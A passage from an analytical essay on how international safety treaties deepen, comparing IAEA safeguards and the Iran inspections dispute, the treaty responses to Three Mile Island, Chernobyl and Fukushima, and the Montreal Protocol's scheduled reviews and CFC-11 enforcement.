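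The IAEA counted 144 states with a protocol in force in June 2025. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), Guinea and Somalia have since joined them, bringing the total to at least 146 by June 2026. Acceptance is wide for a voluntary duty, but the gaps follow a pattern. In 2009 Rosenthal and colleagues identified only six NPT members without nuclear weapons that had more than one nuclear facility and no protocol: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Of these, only Mexico had brought one into force by the end of 2024. Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela had not signed one, and neither had Israel, Pakistan or North Korea.

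Some holdouts object on principle. Brazil opposes making a voluntary measure the standard for all safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project. South Africa, which has its own protocol, wants every state to adopt one but agrees that it should stay voluntary. A state can also accept only part of the access the protocol provides. The US-Saudi nuclear deal proposed in 2026 would allow inspections with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Inspectors would have no comparable right to visit a place like Tarmiya, which Iraq never declared.

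Iran shows how easily a state can reverse a commitment that it never made binding. It signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 but has not ratified it, and applied it provisionally only from January 2016 to February 2021. Since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, the dispute has moved to more basic obligations. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has given the IAEA no access to those sites since the strikes. The agency therefore cannot check Iran's stock of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, although even the pre-1991 rules would entitle it to do so. Further attacks hit nuclear facilities in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News).

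Iran denies that it has abandoned its safeguards agreement. In a February 2026 letter, quoted in a report to the IAEA's Board (IAEA, 2026), it argued that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable. The Associated Press reports that in November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of further attack, but promised to resume full safeguards once conditions allowed (Liechtenstein, 2026). Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September. They have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran disclosed in June 2025, because the bombing began on the day they were due to arrive.

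At the Board's meeting on 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, reports that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, rejected unlimited inspections and replied that the four governments were blaming the victim. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, a ceasefire resolution obliged it to open its sites, but the strikes on Iran have left the agency with less access than before.

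## Nuclear accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

The IAEA also works on reactor safety, where the shocks have been accidents. The debate has focused mainly on Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. Governments responded to all three through the IAEA, but only Chernobyl led to new treaties. Severity cannot fully explain the difference, because Chernobyl and Fukushima both have the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents.

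### Three Mile Island and its guidelines

Early on 28 March 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened to relieve pressure in the reactor and then stuck open. The instruments showed that it had closed, so the operators did not realise that cooling water was escaping, and some of their actions made matters worse. Part of the core melted. The extra radiation dose at the site boundary was about one millisievert, less than most people receive from natural sources in a year. But for several days engineers could not rule out a hydrogen explosion, and the governor advised pregnant women and small children to leave the area.

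Stephen Burns, a US nuclear regulator who worked on the response to all three accidents, describes their legal aftermath in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 101* (2018). After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission concluded that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not ensure an acceptable level of safety with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes. The regulator then required plants to prepare and rehearse emergency plans and to make many technical changes. The industry set up its own inspection body. France improved its plants and procedures, and Sweden decided after a referendum to phase out nuclear power.

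No treaty resulted directly from the accident at Three Mile Island. The IAEA began to send teams of foreign experts to review the operation of power plants, but only where a government invited them. It also joined a system for sharing reports of incidents. The kind of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island had already done so at plants in Ohio and Switzerland, where the operators recognised the fault in time, but the Three Mile Island staff knew of neither case. Work on the reporting system had begun in 1978, so the accident probably sped it up rather than caused it.

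Johan Rautenbach, Wolfram Tonhauser and Anthony Wetherall, three IAEA lawyers, write in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) that the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States jointly asked the agency to prepare a convention on safety cooperation and emergency assistance. They say the prevailing view was that a treaty would take time, and that the agency should first write advisory guidelines on which negotiators might later build. Experts met in 1982, and the IAEA issued guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents and exchanging information in 1985.

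Three Mile Island therefore led to the guidelines, although they took five or six years and were not binding. IAEA members had already worked on a draft treaty on assistance in the 1960s but had given it up as unattainable.

### Five months in 1986

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, ran a test for which they had disabled the automatic shutdown. A power surge destroyed the reactor, and large amounts of radioactive material escaped for about ten days. Wind carried some of it as far as Scandinavia. By July, radiation had killed 28 of the people who responded on the first day. The authorities evacuated about 115,000 people that year. Other countries first learned of the accident from radiation readings in Sweden, because the Soviet government had not told them.

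In early May the leaders of seven large industrial democracies, meeting in Tokyo, urged Moscow to release the information it was withholding. Blix, then head of the IAEA, visited the Soviet Union at its government's invitation. In a televised speech on 14 May, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accused Western powers of exploiting the accident for political gain. He also said that his country was open to stronger international arrangements for notification, assistance and plant safety.

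A week later the IAEA's Board decided to set up groups of government experts to draft agreements on the first two subjects. The agency invited the experts to begin in July. On 26 September, five months after the accident, a special session of its General Conference adopted the Early Notification Convention and the Assistance Convention.

Burns gives three reasons for this speed, apart from the political will that the accident created. The negotiators kept to two subjects on which they could expect easy agreement, chose wording that left governments a great deal of freedom, and had guidelines from 1984 and 1985 as a baseline for the content. Each of the two sets of guidelines covered the subject of one of the conventions. Some neighbouring European countries also had similar bilateral agreements already. The experts' main task was to turn existing recommendations into obligations, and they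 probably could not have finished in one summer if they had started from nothing.

They also kept the legal procedure short. Under the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law), a state could agree to be bound by signing, without ratification, and the treaty took effect thirty days after three states consented. It was in force by 27 October, and the Assistance Convention followed in February 1987. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page on the *Early Notification Convention* now lists 136 parties.

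The convention in effect creates a legally binding channel for reporting accidents. After an accident that may spread radiation abroad, a state must "forthwith notify" the IAEA and the countries at risk. It must then supply whatever it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and its protective measures. Every party must also keep a contact point available at all times.

The Soviet Union gave up little by accepting this duty. Other major powers had already criticised it publicly for its silence in April, and the new rule only required it to report an accident sooner next time. Still, Gorbachev's attitude mattered because the Soviet Union, unlike Iraq, which had lost a war before inspectors exposed its weapons programme, was a superpower that could have obstructed the talks. Nobody can know whether an earlier Soviet leadership would have done so.

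### What the 1986 conventions left out

The notification duty covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which the legal scholar Berthold Moser, in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume, reads as including military reactors. The list omits nuclear weapons and weapons tests, so states "may" notify others of accidents with these but do not have to. Moser attributes the omission to nuclear-armed states' refusal to accept international rules for their weapons. India complained about the omission when it signed the convention.

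The duty is also weaker than it first appears. It applies only if the release could matter for radiological safety in another state, and the government that had the accident makes that judgement. Burns writes that one may wonder whether the Soviet Union would have reported Chernobyl even if the convention had been in force. A party can opt out of binding arbitration when it joins. Under the Assistance Convention, a government that receives a request for help must answer promptly, but it decides how much help it can give. Burns quotes the American nuclear lawyer Carlton Stoiber, who says that both texts are full of "weasel words".

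The largest omission was a binding standard for reactor safety. The negotiators put off the debate about standards to avoid a stalemate, because it could easily have become a debate about Soviet reactor designs. Moser describes the Chernobyl type as so risky that other countries had almost never allowed it to be built. The Soviet Union was still running 17 or 18 of these reactors in 1989. A strict standard might have forced it to rebuild or close them, which would have cost far more than reporting an accident to the IAEA in Vienna.

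After Chernobyl, governments also agreed on some changes to victims' compensation much faster than others. Before 1986, two separate treaty systems governed liability for nuclear accidents, and people in a country under one system usually could not claim for an accident in a country under the other. Attempts to link the systems went back to 1963, and after Chernobyl governments agreed on a protocol to do so by September 1988. Raising the sums that operators must pay took much longer. The revision of one system, the Paris Convention, replaced a maximum of about 21 million dollars with a minimum of 700 million euros. Governments signed it only in 2004, and it had not entered into force when Burns wrote in 2018.

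### Why the Convention on Nuclear Safety took until 1994

People had suggested a treaty on reactor safety since the 1960s. Governments resisted, partly because a power plant, unlike a ship or an aircraft, never leaves the country that regulates it. Chernobyl showed that fallout from a plant could cross borders, but most governments still wanted to control safety themselves. Blix told the Board in May 1986 that responsibility had to remain with national governments, although they might have to meet minimum standards. He said he was not proposing inspections like those under safeguards. In 1988 the agency updated its safety codes, which remained advisory.

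The move towards a treaty came in 1990, when the member states of the European Community proposed a conference on nuclear safety as a contribution to the United Nations environment conference planned for Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Odette Jankowitsch-Prevor, secretary to the group that drafted the convention, traces the convention's political origins to a wish "to prevent rather than cure", in contrast to the hurried work of 1986.

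The end of the Soviet Union and the reunification of Germany gave the idea further momentum, according to Burns. Many governments worried about older Soviet-designed reactors in central and eastern Europe. The convention requires parties to improve existing plants where necessary and, if they cannot, to plan to close them as soon as practically possible. Jankowitsch-Prevor writes that this provision was clearly aimed at those reactors. Chernobyl had drawn attention to the danger, but a treaty seems to have also required the change in European politics four or five years later.

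About a hundred experts from 45 countries met seven times between May 1992 and February 1994. One group, mainly European countries with few or no nuclear plants, wanted a treaty that covered the whole nuclear industry, including waste, and to which negotiators could add detailed standards over time. Some of these countries also wanted mandatory international controls. Regulators from countries with large nuclear programmes preferred a single text, limited to power plants and based on broad principles. The final treaty largely followed the regulators' preferences. In return, the first group obtained a promise of a separate convention on waste, which followed in 1997.

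Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it took effect in October 1996. It needed 22 ratifications to take effect, including 17 from states with a working reactor, while the notification treaty had needed only three. Parties must have a licensing system, regular inspections, emergency plans, and a regulator separate from the bodies promoting nuclear power. There is no penalty for breaking these rules. The drafters called it an "incentive" convention, meaning that encouragement and pressure from fellow regulators would make countries improve.

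### How the peer review works

That pressure comes from reviews scheduled at least every three years. The *Summary Report* of the Convention on Nuclear Safety (2026) covers the most recent one, held in Vienna in April 2026. Each party had to submit a report on its own compliance by September 2025. The others had until mid-December to send written questions, and the answers were due in March. At the meeting, the parties split into seven groups that mixed countries with large, small and no nuclear programmes. Each country presented its report to its group and took further questions. The group then agreed by consensus on an assessment that noted good practices and problems to work on before the next meeting.

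The parties asked 5,481 written questions in this cycle and answered all but 79. ASNR, the French regulator, reports in *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) that it sent questions and comments to more than 80 countries and received over 240. The scrutiny is serious and comes from specialists, but nobody at the meeting can order a country to change a plant. A government that ignores a criticism will probably face it again three years later, with no other consequence.

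Of the 98 parties, 11 did not attend in 2026, 13 submitted no report and 33 asked no written questions. None of the 11 absent countries operates a nuclear power plant, so these gaps in participation matter less for safety than they might seem to.

Rautenbach and colleagues considered the review process a success after its first three meetings. They cited safety improvements and the growing number of countries that published their reports, although discussions at the meetings remained confidential. They were IAEA officials describing a process their own agency supports, and they did not try to show what the parties would have done without it. The reviews plainly exposed national regulators to more outside questioning. It is harder to establish whether they made reactors safer, and up to 2011 they had not led to changes in the convention's text.

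### Fukushima and the Swiss amendment

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid, and a tsunami with waves up to 15 metres high disabled all but one of its diesel generators. Three reactors lost cooling, which damaged the fuel in the first within hours and in the last after about three days. Hydrogen explosions wrecked parts of the site. The earthquake and tsunami killed more than 15,000 people, but Burns reports no deaths from radiation and no significant release outside Japan. Japan contacted the IAEA about an hour and a half after the earthquake, as the Early Notification Convention requires.

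The Fukushima accident came a few weeks before a scheduled review meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The timing made it a good test of whether alarm and a fixed date together are enough to deepen an agreement. The parties issued a statement in April 2011 and agreed to hold an extra meeting in 2012 to discuss the accident. In September 2011 all 151 members of the IAEA endorsed an action plan with twelve main items, including safety assessments, stronger peer reviews and better emergency preparation. The plan encouraged governments to act but did not oblige them to, and it left open whether the treaties should change.

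After Fukushima, Russia proposed that states report an accident within 24 hours, with a first estimate of its severity, and publish their radiation measurements. Too few parties to the Early Notification Convention asked for a conference to consider this, so none took place. Russia, Spain and Switzerland also proposed changes to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The first Swiss proposal would have required international reviews of regulators and plants and ended the confidentiality of the debates. Spain withdrew its proposal, and the 2012 meeting passed the other two to a working group, which mainly produced revisions to guidance documents.

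Switzerland tried again in December 2013 with a shorter text. It would have required governments to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time. Its more demanding second sentence read, "these objectives shall also be applied at existing plants". Under the convention's rules, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can send an amendment to a special conference without consensus. They did so in 2014, with only Canada and the United States voting against.

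Opposition had widened by the time the conference met in February 2015. Russia, the United States and several other major nuclear countries did not support the amendment. Opponents argued that it was unnecessary, because the convention already covered reactor design and the parties had updated its guidance after the accident. They also warned that ratification by two-thirds of the parties might take many years, during which some countries would follow the new rule and others the old one.

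These objections were reasonable, but cost probably mattered too. Countries with many old reactors would have had to show that these plants met an objective written with new ones in mind, which could have meant expensive rebuilding. The compromise that the conference adopted instead, the non-binding Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, supports this reading. Its objective of avoiding long-term contamination applies in full to new plants, while governments are to assess existing plants regularly and make improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable".

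Members of the European Union had already accepted a comparable objective in a binding directive in 2014, so the amendment would have required little new from them. The countries it would have changed most were the ones that refused it. France's regulator warned that the result could lead to two levels of nuclear safety in the world, which is close to what the amendment's opponents had said they wanted to avoid. The Swiss regulator first welcomed the declaration as a success, but by 2018 it was complaining that, outside Europe, only Japan had adopted concrete obligations to upgrade existing plants.

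Burns does not regard the absence of new treaty law as a failure, and argues that work on technical standards and emergency measures was more productive. He is not a neutral judge, because he was a commissioner of the US regulator at the time and his government had opposed the amendment. But much did change without a treaty, and national decisions brought some of the safety improvement that people wanted from an amendment. The European Union tested its reactors against extreme events, US regulators required new equipment and fresh assessments of earthquakes and floods, and Japan reorganised its regulatory system.

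### Why only Chernobyl led to treaties

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation harm in other countries | None | Contamination across much of Europe | No significant release abroad |
| An obvious missing duty that was cheap to accept | Notification and assistance | Notification and assistance | None as obvious, since those duties now existed |
| A text to start from | An abandoned draft from the 1960s | The guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Russian, Spanish and Swiss proposals |
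| Likely cost of the main change proposed | Low | Low | High for countries with old reactors |
| International result | Voluntary reviews and guidelines | Two conventions within five months | An action plan and a non-binding declaration |

Harm across borders is the clearest difference between Chernobyl and the other two accidents. At the time of Three Mile Island, no treaty yet required countries to notify or assist each other. Such duties would have burdened governments just as little as they did after Chernobyl, and three governments asked for a treaty, but most countries could regard the accident as an American problem. Chernobyl contaminated farmland in countries that had no say over the plant and had received no warning. But Chernobyl also killed people quickly, involved official secrecy, and came after the guidelines were ready, and three accidents are too few to separate the effects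 of these factors.

The importance of how heavy a burden an agreement imposes is easier to see within the Chernobyl case, because the shock and most of the governments were the same throughout. Governments accepted light duties in five months, while a treaty on reactor safety took eight years and a major political change in Europe. This fits the idea that the policy window is short and favours texts governments can finish quickly. After Fukushima, Russia proposed a 24-hour deadline for reporting an accident. This would hardly have been a heavy burden, yet not enough governments wanted even to discuss it, which suggests that burden alone does not explain the outcome. Japan had reported promptly, so the accident had not shown that the existing rule was inadequate.

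The response to each accident also affected the response to the next. Three Mile Island produced no treaty, but it led to guidelines that drafters could use in 1986. Chernobyl then led governments to adopt the easiest duties, which left reformers in 2011 with harder ones. Someone who looked only at the first year after each accident would undervalue Three Mile Island, and might expect too much from a later shock in a field where governments have already agreed on the easy measures.

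### Reactors in a war zone

Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. At the 2026 review meeting, one party said that it could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of a nuclear installation in an armed conflict. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) makes clear that the installation was Zaporizhzhia. Russia claims that the plant is now under its jurisdiction and tried to report on it. Britain replied that only Ukraine may do so under the convention, and that the occupation prevents Ukraine's regulator and the plant's operator from doing what the convention requires.

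The war has not changed the binding rules. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi asked the parties to respect the agency's "Seven Indispensable Pillars", principles for keeping plants safe during armed conflict. The parties recorded the problem, called for better emergency preparation and reaffirmed the Vienna Declaration. Their formal decisions were procedural, such as an editorial review of the guidance documents and a survey of how well the process works. At the suggestion of France, Japan and Canada, they will also consider discussing which new types of reactor the convention should cover.

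Even the summary of the meeting, which required consensus, was difficult to agree on, and ASNR reports that much of the debate over it concerned Ukraine. In 1986 the government responsible for the accident offered to accept new duties, whereas Russia disputes Ukraine's ownership of the Zaporizhzhia plant and can object to any text that affirms it. The occupation has also not caused a release comparable to Chernobyl's, so harm to neighbouring countries is still only a risk.

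The danger now extends beyond Ukraine. Xinhua's *IAEA chief says any attacks on nuclear power plants unacceptable* (2026) reports that in July the agency was closely watching the Bushehr plant in Iran, although it had not confirmed a direct attack there. In September, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres warned that attacks on nuclear facilities were increasing, according to Xinhua's *IAEA General Conference opens amid growing nuclear proliferation concerns* (2026).

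Technical standards may change sooner than the Convention on Nuclear Safety, whose parties will hold their next review meeting in April 2029. As Fukushima showed, a reactor needs electricity for cooling even after it shuts down, and fighting can cut its power lines without hitting the plant. World Nuclear News' *Military action near nuclear plants puts external power needs in spotlight* (2026) reports that Grossi was asked in June whether design standards needed revision. He said that the agency reviewed them constantly and suggested a fresh look at the layout of external power lines.

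## Scheduled review that worked: the ozone treaties

Since 1990, the parties to the ozone treaties have used their scheduled meetings to tighten legal limits on one group of chemicals after another. They have done this in years of public alarm and also when few people outside the field were paying attention. The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety question each other every three years, but they cannot use their meetings to order changes to a reactor. The ozone treaties offer stronger evidence than any other safety agreement that routine review can deepen a treaty.

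### A modest start

The ozone layer is the part of the upper atmosphere where ozone gas absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would rise into this layer and release chlorine that destroys ozone. On 22 March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to do research and share information but set no limit on any chemical.

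Governments set the limits in the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), which they signed on 16 September 1987. It froze each industrial country's consumption of the five main CFCs at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then required cuts to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 percent from July 1998. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals had ten more years to comply.

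The treaty, as printed by the UK foreign ministry (FCDO, 1990), set an unusual condition on the 50 percent step. The cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for at least two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. A government that disliked the cut therefore had to win a large majority against it.

### How a review can bind every party

Article 6 requires the parties to assess the limits "beginning in 1990, and at least every four years thereafter", according to *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, an edition of the treaty from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). The parties must appoint expert panels to report beforehand, so delegates start with fresh evidence even if their own ministries have collected none.

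Delegates now use reports from three panels, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute that follows environmental negotiations. The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the state of the ozone layer and the gases that affect it. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how increased ultraviolet light affects people, crops and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel examines which substitutes exist, how well they work and what they cost. Its reports probably matter most for tightening the treaties, because they provide the kind of learning that Koremenos's renegotiation model relies on, and every party can gain from what they find.

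A working group of all the parties discusses the findings and any proposals in the middle of the year, and the Meeting of the Parties decides in the autumn. The Meeting takes place every year, so a proposal that fails one November can return the next. Assessments happen at least every four years, and the parties can act sooner if they have the evidence. They can adjust the limits on any chemical already on the treaty's lists, but they need an amendment to control a new one.

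Under the consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the secretariat circulates a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, provided that this includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. An adopted adjustment binds every party, normally six months after official notice of it goes out.

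If 110 developing and 40 industrial countries vote, a proposal needs at least 100 votes in total, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from industrial ones. Ten countries voting against it cannot block it, but twenty industrial countries can, even if all 110 developing countries are in favour. The rule therefore gives each group a veto without giving one to any single country, which is presumably why both groups could accept it.

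An earlier version protected large consumers instead. A UNEP negotiating draft left open whether adjustments would need a simple or a two-thirds majority, but either way the states in favour had to represent at least half of world consumption. The 1987 treaty adopted the two-thirds majority and kept the consumption requirement. The parties replaced that requirement with the two group majorities in 1990, when they wanted more developing countries to join.

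No parliament has to approve an adjustment, because each state accepted the procedure when it joined the treaty. A government that cannot accept the result can still withdraw. But the treaty restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so leaving would cut off suppliers and customers. The parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, and the voting rule has probably helped, since a government that refuses every compromise risks being outvoted on a text it did not help shape.

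### The CFC limits from 1987 to 1992

The first review took place on time, in London in June 1990. The parties replaced the planned 50 percent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. In the same decision, reprinted in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), they agreed to review the schedule again in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it. They did so in Copenhagen that November and moved the phase-out date from 2000 to 1996.

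The table gives the most that an industrial country could consume in each year, as a percentage of its 1986 level.

| Year | Montreal text, 1987 | After London, 1990 | After Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

London dropped the small cut due in 1993 in exchange for much larger ones later, so its limit for 1994 was looser than the original. But from 1994 through 2000, the 1987 text would have let an industrial country consume a total of 4.85 times its 1986 amount. London reduced this to 2.45 times and Copenhagen to 0.5, apart from exemptions for essential uses and some extra production for developing countries. The 1987 text would also have allowed consumption at half the 1986 level indefinitely.

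The same governments used both legal routes in London in the same week, so the two can be compared directly. The adjustment to the CFC limits entered into force for all parties on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months after the meeting. The London Amendment, which added new chemicals such as the solvent carbon tetrachloride, entered into force only on 10 August 1992, according to a United Nations treaty handbook. Only 65 parties had ratified it by July 1993. The political will was presumably much the same for both, so most of the delay came from ratification.

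### Tightening after the headlines stopped

The parties adjusted the limits again in 1995, 1997, 1999 and 2007. In 1995 they agreed that industrial countries would stop using methyl bromide, a fumigant for soil and crops, by 2010, and in 1997 they moved the date up to 2005. In 2007 they agreed to phase out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry had adopted as a less harmful replacement for CFCs, about ten years earlier than planned. There was no ozone disaster that year, but the parties had better information on alternatives, and many also wanted to slow global warming, to which HCFCs contribute.

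The Kigali Amendment of 2016 went further by covering hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), another family of substitutes. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but many of them are powerful greenhouse gases. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), world consumption of HFCs was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year in 2016, mainly because they were replacing the chemicals that the treaty had banned. The ban had therefore contributed to a new problem, which the parties' own experts could measure.

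Delegates agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, on the morning of 15 October 2016, after seven years of negotiations and an all-night session. Most industrial countries must cut HFC production and consumption by 85 percent by 2036. Most developing countries must cut by 80 percent by 2045, and a smaller group that includes India has until 2047 to reach 85 percent. The secretariat cites a projection that the cuts will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

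Because HFCs were new to the treaty, the parties had to use an amendment. It entered into force in January 2019, and by October 2026, ten years after it was agreed, 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it. The other 23 are still not bound by its limits on HFCs, whereas an adjustment would have bound all the parties within months. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

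Kigali is the clearest example of deepening without a shock, but the yearly meetings did not produce it alone. Island states that feared rising seas first proposed controls on HFCs in 2009, and China and India resisted for years. An understanding between the American and Chinese presidents in 2013 and the Paris climate agreement of December 2015 both made the deal easier to reach. The meetings allowed supporters to raise the proposal again each year until the politics changed. If it had depended on public alarm, it would have had little chance of surviving seven years of refusal.

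### How much the ozone hole explains

The usual objection to this account is that the ozone treaties had a shock too. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. According to the United Nations treaty handbook (2018), this discovery and the earlier warnings about CFCs prompted governments to agree on both the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol.

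News of the Antarctic ozone hole cannot have prompted the Vienna Convention, because the paper reporting it appeared in May 1985, two months after governments adopted the convention. By then, the Vienna conference had also asked UNEP to prepare talks on a protocol that would add limits, to be signed in 1987 if possible.

The hole could still have influenced what governments agreed to in Montreal. By 1987 it was famous, but nobody had shown what caused it. Some scientists blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others suggested changes in the sun's activity or in the movement of polar air. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that because the cause was uncertain, the delegates deliberately left the hole out of their discussions and relied on computer models of gradual ozone loss. The treaty's preamble is consistent with his account. It refers to emissions that "can significantly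 deplete" the ozone layer, describes the limits as precautionary and does not mention Antarctica.

Benedick had reasons to present the treaty as a triumph of foresight, and ministers may well have had the ozone hole in mind even though it was left out of the formal talks. Newspapers and television had shown the hole to voters in most of the negotiating countries, which probably made a weak treaty harder to defend at home. But the delegates could not use the hole as proof that CFCs were to blame, and they settled on a cautious 50 percent cut.

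The objection is stronger for the London review. Research flights into the ozone hole in August and September 1987 detected chlorine compounds where the ozone was vanishing, but the scientists announced their results only after the signing in Montreal. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that CFCs were the main cause and that ozone had also declined over the populated northern latitudes. When the parties met in London two years later, the evidence was much more alarming than it had been in 1987, and they would probably have tightened the treaty under almost any procedure.

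Even the 1992 review came after a scare. In February of that year NASA, the American space agency, announced that it had found high levels of chlorine compounds over the far north and that an ozone hole might open there too. The US Senate voted unanimously for a faster phase-out, and President George H. W. Bush promised to end most American production by the end of 1995. The hole did not appear that spring. The alarm very likely affected how far the parties went in Copenhagen, but it did not create the meeting or put a faster phase-out on the agenda, because the parties had scheduled the review and stated its purpose in the London decision a year and a half before NASA's announcement.

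Shock and review are thus hard to separate in the first two rounds, so the later rounds, though less famous, are better evidence for scheduled review. If alarm had driven the tightening alone, it should have stopped as the subject left the news in the mid-1990s. Instead the parties set a date for ending methyl bromide use and then made it earlier, shortened the phase-out of HCFCs and added controls on a new family of gases. A fixed timetable alone does not explain this progress, because the NPT's reviews had also followed one for two decades before 1991 without closing the known gaps in nuclear inspections. The ozone meetings also had expert reports on costs and the power to act on them.

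### Substitutes and money

The parties also had an easier problem than most. A small number of companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and several of them could expect to sell the replacements. The largest, DuPont of the United States, had opposed regulation for years. In 1986 it said it could develop substitutes in about five years if governments created a market for them, and in March 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs altogether.

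The ozone treaty clearly stopped people from using CFCs they would otherwise have used. CFCs remained cheap and worked well in existing equipment, and in the mid-1990s smugglers made large profits by bringing them into the United States and Europe. Someone following Downs and colleagues could argue that the treaty was shallow because companies would have changed products anyway. They might have done so eventually, but the limits helped bring about the substitutes, since few firms would pay to develop a replacement for a chemical that their competitors could sell indefinitely. Each round of limits gave industry a reason to find alternatives, and the technology panel could report at the next review that a stricter limit had become affordable.

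This is close to the invented example in which trial inspections lowered the estimated cost of an agreement from 40 units to 8. But the ozone limits changed the actual cost, while an inspection trial only reveals it.

Developing countries needed money as well as cheaper chemicals. In London the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs of converting these countries' factories. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*, an executive committee manages the fund, and United Nations agencies and the World Bank carry out its projects. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had refused to accept limits without financial help.

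The fund helps explain why the treaty could become both deep and nearly universal, which Downs and colleagues thought might be difficult. It also limits what other negotiators can learn from the case. A review can recommend a stricter rule at any time, but the ozone parties could usually also offer reluctant governments a working substitute and outside funding to buy it. It is hard to say how many of the adjustments would have passed without the substitutes and funding. Those affecting rich countries probably would have, but most of the later ones affecting developing countries probably would not.

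### The CFC-11 emissions

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, an atmospheric scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and his colleagues reported that someone was probably making CFC-11 again. The gas had been common in insulating foam, and the treaty had banned nearly all production worldwide since 2010. The amount in the atmosphere was still falling, but much more slowly than it should have been. They calculated that yearly emissions after 2012 were about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, above the average for the previous decade. Leaks from the shrinking stock of CFC-11 in old refrigerators and buildings could not easily explain an increase.

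The ozone treaties already had regular meetings and expert panels when the suspected violation emerged, so the parties did not have to set up a commission or argue about its authority to investigate. A working group of the parties was due to meet in Vienna from 9 to 14 July (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary of the 40th Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group*, 2018), and delegates took up the problem there. At their annual meeting in Quito that November, the parties asked the scientific and technology panels to investigate and called on governments to share what they knew.

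Scientists then used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Campaigners had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who openly said they used CFC-11. The Chinese government reported that its inspectors had found far less illegal production than the estimates implied, but it increased inspections and closed some illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the increase.

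This was a good result, and it came within about two years, but it came from enforcing the existing limit, which was already zero and could not be tightened. The episode exposed a weakness in how compliance is checked. Parties report their own production, no international inspectors visit factories, and the monitoring stations cover only part of the world. If the factories had been in a region with no station downwind, scientists could still have seen global emissions rising but might not have been able to locate the source.

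The comparable discovery in Iraq led to wider inspection rights after six years. The ozone parties have had longer and have agreed on much less. In 2025 they adopted a decision on regional atmospheric monitoring (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). The Ozone Secretariat reports that their November 2026 meeting ended without a decision on arrangements for countries that might host new stations. Successful enforcement may have reduced the pressure for better monitoring. Governments may also be more willing to accept limits on a few chemicals than outside scrutiny of their factories, even under a treaty where they otherwise cooperate well.

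### The reviews in 2025 and 2026

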